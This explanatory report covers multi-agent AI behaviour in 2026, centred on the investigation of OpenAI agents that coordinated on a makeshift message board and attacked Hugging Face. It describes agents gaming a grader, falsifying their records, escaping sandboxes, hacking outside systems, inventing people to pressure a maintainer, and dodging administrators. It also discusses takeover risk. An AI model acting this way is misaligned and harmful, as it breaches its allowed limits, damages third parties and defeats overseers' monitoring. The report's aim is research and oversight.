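Those users might have had reasons that a speed test wouldn't measure, such as having staff who knew only Go. When agents stop and ask a human, their users still make the decision, whereas the tournament settled it without them. Anthropic counts both outcomes as truces, so we can't tell from the 98% how often humans made the decision.

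Anderson thinks it is important to know how readily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group gives it, because strong deference to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely. He also sees a danger in the opposite tendency, since an agent trained to keep its goal may take extreme action or resist correction. The agents ended their fights over the backend by negotiating and keeping agreements, but the same ability would also help a cartel like those Claude agents formed in Anthropic's pricing games.

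### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic also tested whether agents achieve more by working together. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent then decided which of the reported flaws were new and real. For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code alone.

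With Mythos Preview, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The agents with a forum also used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure a model's work. The independent agents had to stay within the core code, while the agents with a forum could search anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside the core.

| Search | Tokens used | Flaws found | Flaws per million tokens |
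|---|---|---|---|
| **With a forum, all code** | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |
| **With a forum, core code only** | 27 million | about 133 | 4.9 |
| **Independent agents** | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |

The forum group's apparent advantage therefore falls from 3 times to about 1.5 times. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The remaining gap could be chance, because a count of 21 flaws could easily have been 16 or 26, and 26 would be 4.0 per million tokens.

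But this way of matching the area puts the agents with the forum at a disadvantage, because it leaves out the flaws they found outside the core code while still counting the tokens they spent there. If half their tokens went on that other code, their rate in the core was 9.9 flaws per million tokens, three times that of the independent agents. A fairer test would give 45 agents the same freedom to choose where to search and remove only the forum. In the actual comparison, the forum, the choice of area and the peer review all changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered.

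The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they complement each other. The number is small partly because the independent agents found only 21 flaws and never searched the places where the agents with the forum made half of their finds. The 12 shared flaws are still a large share, 57%, of what the independent agents found.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. If the 21 flaws were a fair sample of all the flaws in the core code, the forum group's 133 would be about 57% of a total of about 230. Both searches used the same model and probably found the easiest flaws first, so the real total is likely to be higher.

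The independent search used 6.5 million tokens and found nine flaws that the forum group had missed. The forum group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with another 6.5 million tokens it would probably have found more than 60 additional flaws, about half of them in the core code. On these figures, running both methods is worthwhile mainly for a defender who needs to find as many of the core flaws as possible.

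The agents with the forum also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will eventually outperform independent search. Anderson thinks it may already help more in real attacks than in this test, because a count of separate flaws would miss two advantages. Many agents acting at once can do more before a defender responds, and agents can tell each other what kind of weakness to look for, which makes it easier to combine several weaknesses into one attack.

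### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. It chose this task because programmers building one product depend on one another's work, whereas an agent searching for flaws can ignore the others. The agents in each group were copies of the same Claude model, one of five tested, and shared a forum and a code repository.

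Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, and the change takes effect once somebody merges it into the main version. As groups grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and this share fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The proposed changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

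The merge rate would fall somewhat in larger groups even if the agents worked just as carefully. Suppose any two pull requests have a 1% chance of conflicting and each agent has one open. A given request then avoids every conflict 91% of the time in a group of 10 (0.99⁹) and 45% of the time in a group of 80 (0.99⁷⁹). A falling merge rate shows that the agents need a better way to divide the work as their number grows, but it doesn't prove that they behave worse in larger groups.

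Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic scored each agent's code sharing by averaging the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files in which the agent itself wrote a larger share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never shares a file scores 0. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high sharing score.

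Keeping to one's own files can work as a convention, since an agent avoids conflicts by staying out of files that others treat as theirs. It could also be a habit that each copy already has, without any influence from the others. It isn't necessarily bad, since human engineers deliberately split large programs into parts that different people can change separately. The score can't be used to tell a sensible division like this from agents ignoring each other.

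All of the games were poor, so their quality doesn't settle the matter either. They had baffling interfaces, were very hard to learn and ran at speeds that didn't suit people. Anthropic concludes that the models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

Changing how the agents were organised had little effect. One version of the prompt told them to form teams, a second listed which teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Shen and colleagues likewise found that the structure of their consultancy hardly changed how ethical its plans were. But when every game is bad, the benefit of a better structure would be hard to detect. Anthropic also averages its published merge rates over the three prompts, so a reader cannot check whether the agents with a chief executive had fewer conflicts.

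### A village of different models

All three experiments come from one company, which tested only its own models and published the results on its website rather than in a peer-reviewed journal. The move from force to truces also reflects well on its newest models, so an outside replication would be valuable.

Each group also contained only copies of a single model. Copies are likely to escalate in the same way at the same moment, while a mixed group might contain one agent that gives in early or one that exploits the others' restraint. Testing this requires groups that differ only in their models. *Emergence World* (2026) uses such groups in five simulated worlds with the same ten characters, tools and map. Four worlds each run on one developer's model, and the fifth mixes the models.

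AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, has let models from different developers work together every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory it writes itself, and all the agents can talk in a group chat. The organisers usually set a new goal each week. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the human role as set-up only, but the organisers say they also send up to four steering messages a week and have to approve most of the agents' attempts to contact people.

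In March 2026, twelve of these agents also built a role-playing game for the web browser. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), they had a playable version after nine days, with more than 300 pull requests in one repository. They had much more time than the 12 hours in Anthropic's experiment, so their better outcome is not evidence that mixed groups work better. A Claude model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

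The goal included a contest in which every agent rolled a virtual die each morning, and any agent that rolled a one secretly tried to slip references to eggs into the game. The others could vote a suspect out for the day. The agents responded by writing a program that scanned for banned words and by requiring two reviewers for every pull request. Only two references got through, one of them a shape drawn with numbers, which a word scanner could not catch.

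AI Digest's summary suggests that structured review can work even when about 25% of the participants are saboteurs. But assigning the role with a fair die would produce only 17% on average, and some saboteurs didn't try to sabotage the game. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that GPT-5.1 forgot to and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Sonnet 4.5 also refused the next day, which AI Village describes as contagion, but the two Sonnet models come from the same developer and could have reached the same decision separately. Both later agreed to play the saboteur.

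The voting worked less well than the code review. GPT-5 had technical problems and had gone quiet, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found the word "egg" encoded in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code, and the group voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. The others went along with DeepSeek-V3.2's mistake, even though they ran on different models. Their unanimity would have been strong evidence if each agent had examined the code.

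False information had spread in the same way during 2025. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts for an event, and every other agent came to treat the list as real. The search for it took more than eight hours. AI Village calls such episodes existence proofs, because they show that something can happen but not how often it does. The project runs only one copy of each model, with one history, so observers cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the model's character or from what that copy happens to remember.

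The organisers did run a comparison in one case, a competition to complete as many video games as possible. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more. In reruns without this sharing, the agents stayed with whichever game they had started, which is good evidence that the chat had influenced their choices. AI Village has also given some of its goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group.

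Working together can also make agents less willing to accept correction. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the project, describes how the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents thought the humans were trying to deceive them. The agents' logs seemed to support their belief but were evidence only that they had searched.

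Something similar happened during the egg contest, when the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day, an administrator explained that the fault had been real. The others acknowledged this but let their vote stand. One of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues", a note it would read as fact in later sessions.

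## The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work alone, each in its own isolated environment, whereas the agents in AI Village were supposed to talk to one another. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

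### Isolated agents with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, and an agent passes by using that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. To find the limits of the models' ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. From 7 July it started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

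Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way.

Agents that were stuck kept looking for another way to pass. Many searched the same internal server, from which all the agents could install software. OpenAI had not intended the server for communication, but the agents found they could leave text on it for others to read.

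Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones, so agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. This is strong evidence that a common cause, being stuck, brought agents to the board. An agent with a solvable task would usually finish before it had any reason to look around. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

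Agents had been leaving notes on the server since May, when one asked during training whether anyone had a file it couldn't reach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The staff on call said the run did not need to be stopped. The server failed under the load on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it two days later, erasing the old messages.

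The replacement accidentally tested whether the habit depended on those messages. The new runs began on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages again. They had no old messages to copy, so the tendency must have come from the models and their situation. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the earlier board existed.

### How the board grew

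The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Another board had started about five hours earlier, but far fewer agents used it.

| Time | Agents that had taken part | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Three hours after the first message** | 53 | 1,188 |
| **Six hours after the first message** | 76 | 1,953 |
| **End of 13 July** | about 1,200 | over 70,000, including files |

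The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three, whereas an epidemic speeds up at first as the number of carriers grows. Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. A message could reach only agents already looking at the server, so the supply of stuck agents probably limited the board's growth more than the persuasiveness of the messages did.

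Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by a forbidden route, because they expected the grader to find this in the agent's records and fail it.

OpenAI ran no such check. Any of these agents could have submitted its flag and passed. Instead, the group spent days looking for ways to fool a grader that did not exist. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, a column that draws on OpenAI's account, this did not improve their scores. The mistake was hard to discover because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so no agent that tried the simple solution could report the result to the others.

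This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking there for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how grading worked. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code there. About 700 agents took part. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and four private code repositories before the company shut them out on 13 July.

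### Delegation, vetoes and mailboxes

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and much more of its budget left. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The projects included altering the records that a grader might read and replacing the software that agents were supposed to break into.

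Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on its first day and about 5% by 11 July. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator, but the sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

The group therefore had leaders but did not depend on any one of them. Other agents sent about 90% of the assignments, and others led the attack on Hugging Face. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes a hierarchy based on merit. That description fits one agent, which began directing others after it made a breakthrough in the attack. But the main coordinator took over the founder's work largely because it had spare budget.

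Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. Many ordinary members stopped too, so the fall doesn't show that the group needed its coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know what stopped the agents.

To avoid interfering with one another's work, agents posted holds to ask others to leave something alone and vetoes to object to a proposed action. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file went silent. Another agent checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

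A veto could also restrain the group. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, though it did not object to breaking into the company's servers. The first agent then dropped the idea.

The mailboxes show how a convention formed. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had grown too long. It then tried to reply through a third agent's mailbox, but that agent didn't have one. The third agent eventually adopted the practice, other agents copied it, and by 13 July about 19,500 entries on the board used mailboxes.

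Two similar agents with the same problem could invent the mailbox separately, but it became a convention only when other agents began to check and copy it. Unlike a letter in the naming game, a mailbox had an advantage of its own, because its owner had less to read, and this probably helped it spread.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. Nineteen agents published the keys needed for these checks within about two and a half hours, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

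Human programmers use all these techniques, and the models' training data surely described them, so the agents did not have to invent anything. They still had to recognise which problem they faced and adopt the same solution, and nobody had told them to do either.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Each agent could have several motives.

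| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **A solution to the task, or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or login details** | 66 |
| **Exploring in case something useful turned up** | 44 |
| **An assignment or a division of labour** | 25 |
| **Resetting the software the agent had to break into** | 25 |
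| **Helping peers or strengthening the group** | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, which fits the second group better than the first. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

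The table covers only agents that joined. If nearly all the agents that stayed out also wanted information about the scorer, that motive cannot explain why some joined and others didn't. The classification also had no category for agents that joined because others had, so it provides little evidence about imitation.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. As in the simulated consultancies, an agent that objected did not stop the others.

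Agents usually shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and often took on work that others had proposed without considering whether it would help with their own tasks. Economists would expect some agents to free-ride, using others' discoveries without contributing anything themselves, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice this.

The agents' incentives make this less surprising. Any number of agents can use the same trick for fooling a grader, whereas a fish caught by one agent is no longer available to the others. One agent's pass did not lower another's score, so sharing carried no penalty. An agent with an impossible task also had little else to do with its remaining budget. OpenAI had given each agent a separate local goal, but these goals did not conflict, and a general way to cheat would have helped with almost all of them.

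The evidence that the agents did not free-ride is also weak. The investigators ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts, including one for agents helping their peers but none for agents that took without giving.

### From 20% to over 90%

Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. About 20% of them were working on Hugging Face before one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers. Another agent repeated this and posted its method, and participation rose to over 90%. The sharp rise began a little over an hour after the discovery, and most of the agents that joined did so within the next few hours.

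A common cause cannot explain this timing by itself, because the agents had the same models and the same kinds of task the day before, when most of them were working on something else. The posted success changed what they did, so the agents influenced one another.

The post could have worked by changing the payoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every agent thinks its current project has a 3% chance of helping it pass and that attacking Hugging Face has a 1% chance. If the post raises the estimate for attacking to 10%, every agent expects to do better by switching, even if no other agent does.

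In a threshold model, agents join because enough others have. About 100 of the 533 agents were already involved, so any agent that needed to see only that many participants should have joined earlier. A threshold could still explain much of the rise if the news persuaded some agents and their growing number then persuaded the rest. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

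The shared change in payoffs is the better explanation, because it accounts for when the rise began and fits the near-universal interest in the scorer. The common cause explains why the agents responded so uniformly. Most ran on one model, most were stuck, and they shared a false belief about grading, so news that persuaded one was likely to persuade the others. The same post might have influenced far fewer agents in a more varied group.

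Researchers could test this further with the existing records, because Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the time of most actions to within a minute or so. If payoffs drove the rise, agents should have joined soon after reading the post, however many others had already joined. If thresholds mattered, some agents should have read the post, carried on with their own work, and switched only after more agents had joined.

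An experiment would be better still. Researchers could return an agent to the moment before it read the post, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents, and change what it reads. One version of the post would report the success without mentioning participants, and another would show hundreds of participants but no success. OpenAI has locked away the research model, but it could run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol.

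The figure of over 90% includes agents that took part only briefly and leaves out agents that had just found the board.

### Giving up a run for the group

Some agents ran experiments that could help only other agents. Grading started after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so to learn how grading worked, agents left behind small programs that would report to the board during grading. This is the clearest case of the group doing something that its members could not do separately.

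Other experiments could ruin the chance of passing for the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs.

An agent might agree because the others can gain more than it loses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of passing and must give it up to run an experiment. The experiment has a 10% chance of working, and if it works, 300 other agents each become one percentage point more likely to pass. On average, the others gain 300 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.3 passes, while the volunteer loses 0.02.

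An agent that cares only about its own result will refuse, because it gets nothing in return for giving up its 2% chance of passing. But an agent should accept if it values another's pass at more than one fifteenth (0.02/0.3) of its own. If its chance of passing were 50%, it would have to value another's pass at more than 1.67 times its own. An agent with almost nothing to lose can therefore make a dramatic sacrifice even if it cares only slightly about others.

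Even selfish agents could want everyone to follow a rule of volunteering when asked. Before they know which of the 301 agents will have to volunteer, each has a 1 in 301 chance of losing 0.02. That is an expected loss of about 0.00007, which is less than the 0.001 or so that each expects to gain from the experiment. But once an agent is chosen, it does better by breaking the rule. This may be why recruiters appealed to promises as well as to the benefit for others.

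In one case, an agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its commitment. The agent noted that it was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the value to the others outweighed this. It appears to have gone ahead with the experiment.

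The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind made the opposite choice. It was more than 90% confident in the evidence for its flag, and it removed its own program minutes before submitting because a malfunction might have made the agent fail. Both decisions fit the calculation, but two cases are too few to confirm it. A better test would compare how likely agents thought they were to pass with how often they volunteered.

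The volunteers were also wrong about what they were giving up. An agent that put its chance of passing at 2% because it was poisoned could have submitted its flag and almost certainly passed. The others could have done the same, so they had little to gain from the experiment. The sacrifice could be rational given what the agents believed, even though it was a waste under OpenAI's actual grading.

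### Training to work with other agents

The calculation assumes that the agents weighed costs and benefits, but they may have been doing what they were trained to do. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to handle part of a task. The models do this through an official messaging tool. A subagent normally has the same goal as the agent that started it, so it has good reason to accept assignments, share results and put the common task first.

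OpenAI believes that what the agents learned from this training carried over to situations where they had no such tool. In rare cases during training, agents found notes on shared systems, inferred that other agents were present and began to exchange answers. Training then rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

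This explains why agents started using the board so quickly, why they took orders from strangers, and why nobody noticed free-riding. Leech and Fraser argue that the agents treated the board as an authority apparently equal to their developer, as a subagent might treat the agent directing it. Some agents also reported problems to the board instead of to a human.

A comparison between the two models suggests the same conclusion. About 10% of the agents on the board ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of those in the attack did. If these rounded figures are right, roughly 60% of the board's agents running on the research model joined the attack, compared with about 30% of those running on Sol. The research model's training particularly emphasised collaboration, but it also emphasised persistence. The two models may also have had different tasks and budgets, so the gap does not show which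 kind of training mattered.

OpenAI found that agents also cheated and probed the surrounding systems more as training went on, because they sometimes earned rewards that way. This may have led the agents to look for a forbidden route. Their training in collaboration does not explain why they tried to cheat, but it may explain why they did so together.

The pattern is still emergent despite the training, because no one instructed the agents to form this group. But if OpenAI's explanation is right, cooperation should be weaker in models without such training, and self-interested agents might not have organised themselves as readily.

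Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. If unapproved coordination then becomes rarer, that will show that the new training works, but not that the earlier training for collaboration caused the coordination. To test that, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they were trained for collaboration, and give both the same impossible tasks.

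### What the evidence leaves out

The investigators found their main set of 1,196 transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they did not study the tens of thousands that never did. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. The figure of over 90% describes agents that had already spent hours among others who were discussing how to cheat, so it is not the chance that a typical agent on these models would attack a company.

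The investigation also had no control group of agents with the same models, tasks and budgets but no way to communicate. Many agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board, and some would probably have kept trying without it, so the board's effect is hard to measure.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the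 text.

The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. After the investigators asked for more, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 to an agent in their data. They did not discover that agents had falsified parts of their own records until they had this larger set.

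At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsifications. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. But the falsified entries also appeared in the transcripts the investigators read, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI provided, or if the two teams looked at different attempts.

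GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators could not read them all in six days. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

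Sol may have excused the agents' deception, and may also have exaggerated how well they worked together. The message counts are fairly reliable because they came from simple text searches, but the table of motives depends on Sol's judgement. Having a model from another developer classify the same 100 agents would be a useful check.

### Later evidence and the dispute over severity

Some evidence has since come from outside OpenAI. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reconstructs the attack from traces that the agents left in public. It found that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched the company's internal messages for information about their own evaluation. The search supports the view that agents wanted to learn about grading, using data that OpenAI did not select. However, public traces mainly show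 what agents did, and much less about why they did it.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives a personal view of how alarming the attack was, and it goes further than the joint investigation. Cotra had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. The size of the group, the amount of messaging and the agents' willingness to make sacrifices surprised her. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and she is not sure there will be another warning.

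There is no agreed scale for measuring "halfway". The agents' aim was narrow, to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. Cotra's case is stronger on what the agents were prepared to do. Hundreds of them broke into another company for this modest goal, and the methods they developed to fool a grader could also mislead a human reading the same records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The July attack is only indirect evidence for this forecast about future models.

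OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers. It also reports preliminary tests in which the instructions and software used in its public products made models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Even that reduction might not prevent an attack by a large group. If 1% of 20,000 agents would otherwise make the attempt, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about two, and in July a single post reporting success led hundreds of other agents to join in.

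## Other incidents, and agents observed on public platforms

OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier. If the attack depended on one company's models, training and faulty test, we should rarely see separate agents coordinate without permission elsewhere.

### Accounts left for the next agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such coordination in its own tests the same month. To compare two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking, it ran seven models on them 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 19 actions in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations on the internet.

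| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to this, a result at least this bad for Mythos 5 would occur only about 2% of the time, but the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

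Coordination between the agents was a smaller part of the incident. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI had started the runs separately, and nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

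The earlier agent clearly affected what the later ones did, because they could not have reused an account that nobody had created. It may not have made their behaviour worse, since without it they might have created accounts of their own. AISI could test this by repeating the runs on a simulated copy of GitHub, with the messages present in half of the runs.

This case involves another developer's model and another organisation's test, so unsanctioned coordination is not unique to OpenAI. Anderson considers it less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. He suspects that Anthropic also trains its models to work as subagents. OpenAI blames such training for much of its own agents' behaviour. Anderson would find that explanation less worrying than the alternative, that agents learn by themselves that recruiting others is a good way to reach almost any goal.

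### A message board on a dormant wiki

Another case involves OpenAI's agents doing a different kind of task. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which independent researchers published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language programming site that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

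The agents had to answer a timed series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts on the web. They had long breaks between questions to prepare in, but they didn't know what the next question would be. OpenAI meant them only to read the web, but they found a way to post on it, which let them use one another's answers.

The board started on 24 May with lists of useful links. From 16 June the agents addressed one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June an agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. Posting stopped on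 22 June, the day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared, and resumed only briefly in July.

The reply after 14 minutes is good evidence that agents influenced one another. The jump on 16 June is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may have started a large batch of agents that day. The researchers could read only the posts, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could also read the agents' reasoning.

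The agents signed their posts with about 3,700 different names, an average of fewer than five posts per name. The board behind the Hugging Face attack averaged nearly 60 messages and files per agent. The comparison is rough because an agent could use several names, but it suggests that agents used the wiki more for leaving answers than for organising projects.

It is still unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. In game theory, a focal point is a choice that people can all settle on without communicating. For example, two travellers who forgot to agree on where to meet might both go to the main railway station. Willison suggests that training may have created a focal point here. If agents earned rewards after using the wiki, later versions of the model could have been inclined to look there from the start.

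Similar habits could also have brought the agents together. While looking for traces of agents, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from another developer, which old wikis would accept posts of this kind. Its second answer was the software family that DSEwiki belongs to. Models with similar knowledge may search the same places in the same order. That would explain why the agents looked at this type of wiki, but not why they chose this one. OpenAI could test this by giving the task to a version of the model from before May.

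The researchers think the wiki agents were probably a different group from the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, although The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) attributes both incidents to the same group. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the agents in the Hugging Face attack had to break out of a closed environment.

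Even if the groups were distinct, the two cases are not independent evidence. These agents made their first known attempt to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and agents began leaving messages on OpenAI's internal server on 12 May. Dates this close suggest a common cause, perhaps a change in a model or its training.

### What outsiders can find

Volunteers soon reported more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry teacher's wiki with nearly 30 edits by agents, and text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on Iowa cancer statistics. But *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) cautions that most finds consist of a handful of posts. Nobody has independently confirmed much of the material or traced most of the sites to a company.

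One volunteer found new sites by having his own agent search for the odd names and phrases that the wiki agents had used. This method is good at finding more agents from the same group, but it would miss agents that wrote differently. The growing list therefore shows that OpenAI's agents spread their messages widely, but it is weak evidence about whether other companies' agents do the same.

Companies' own disclosures are just as uneven. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days, but no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such an incident. OpenAI later published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

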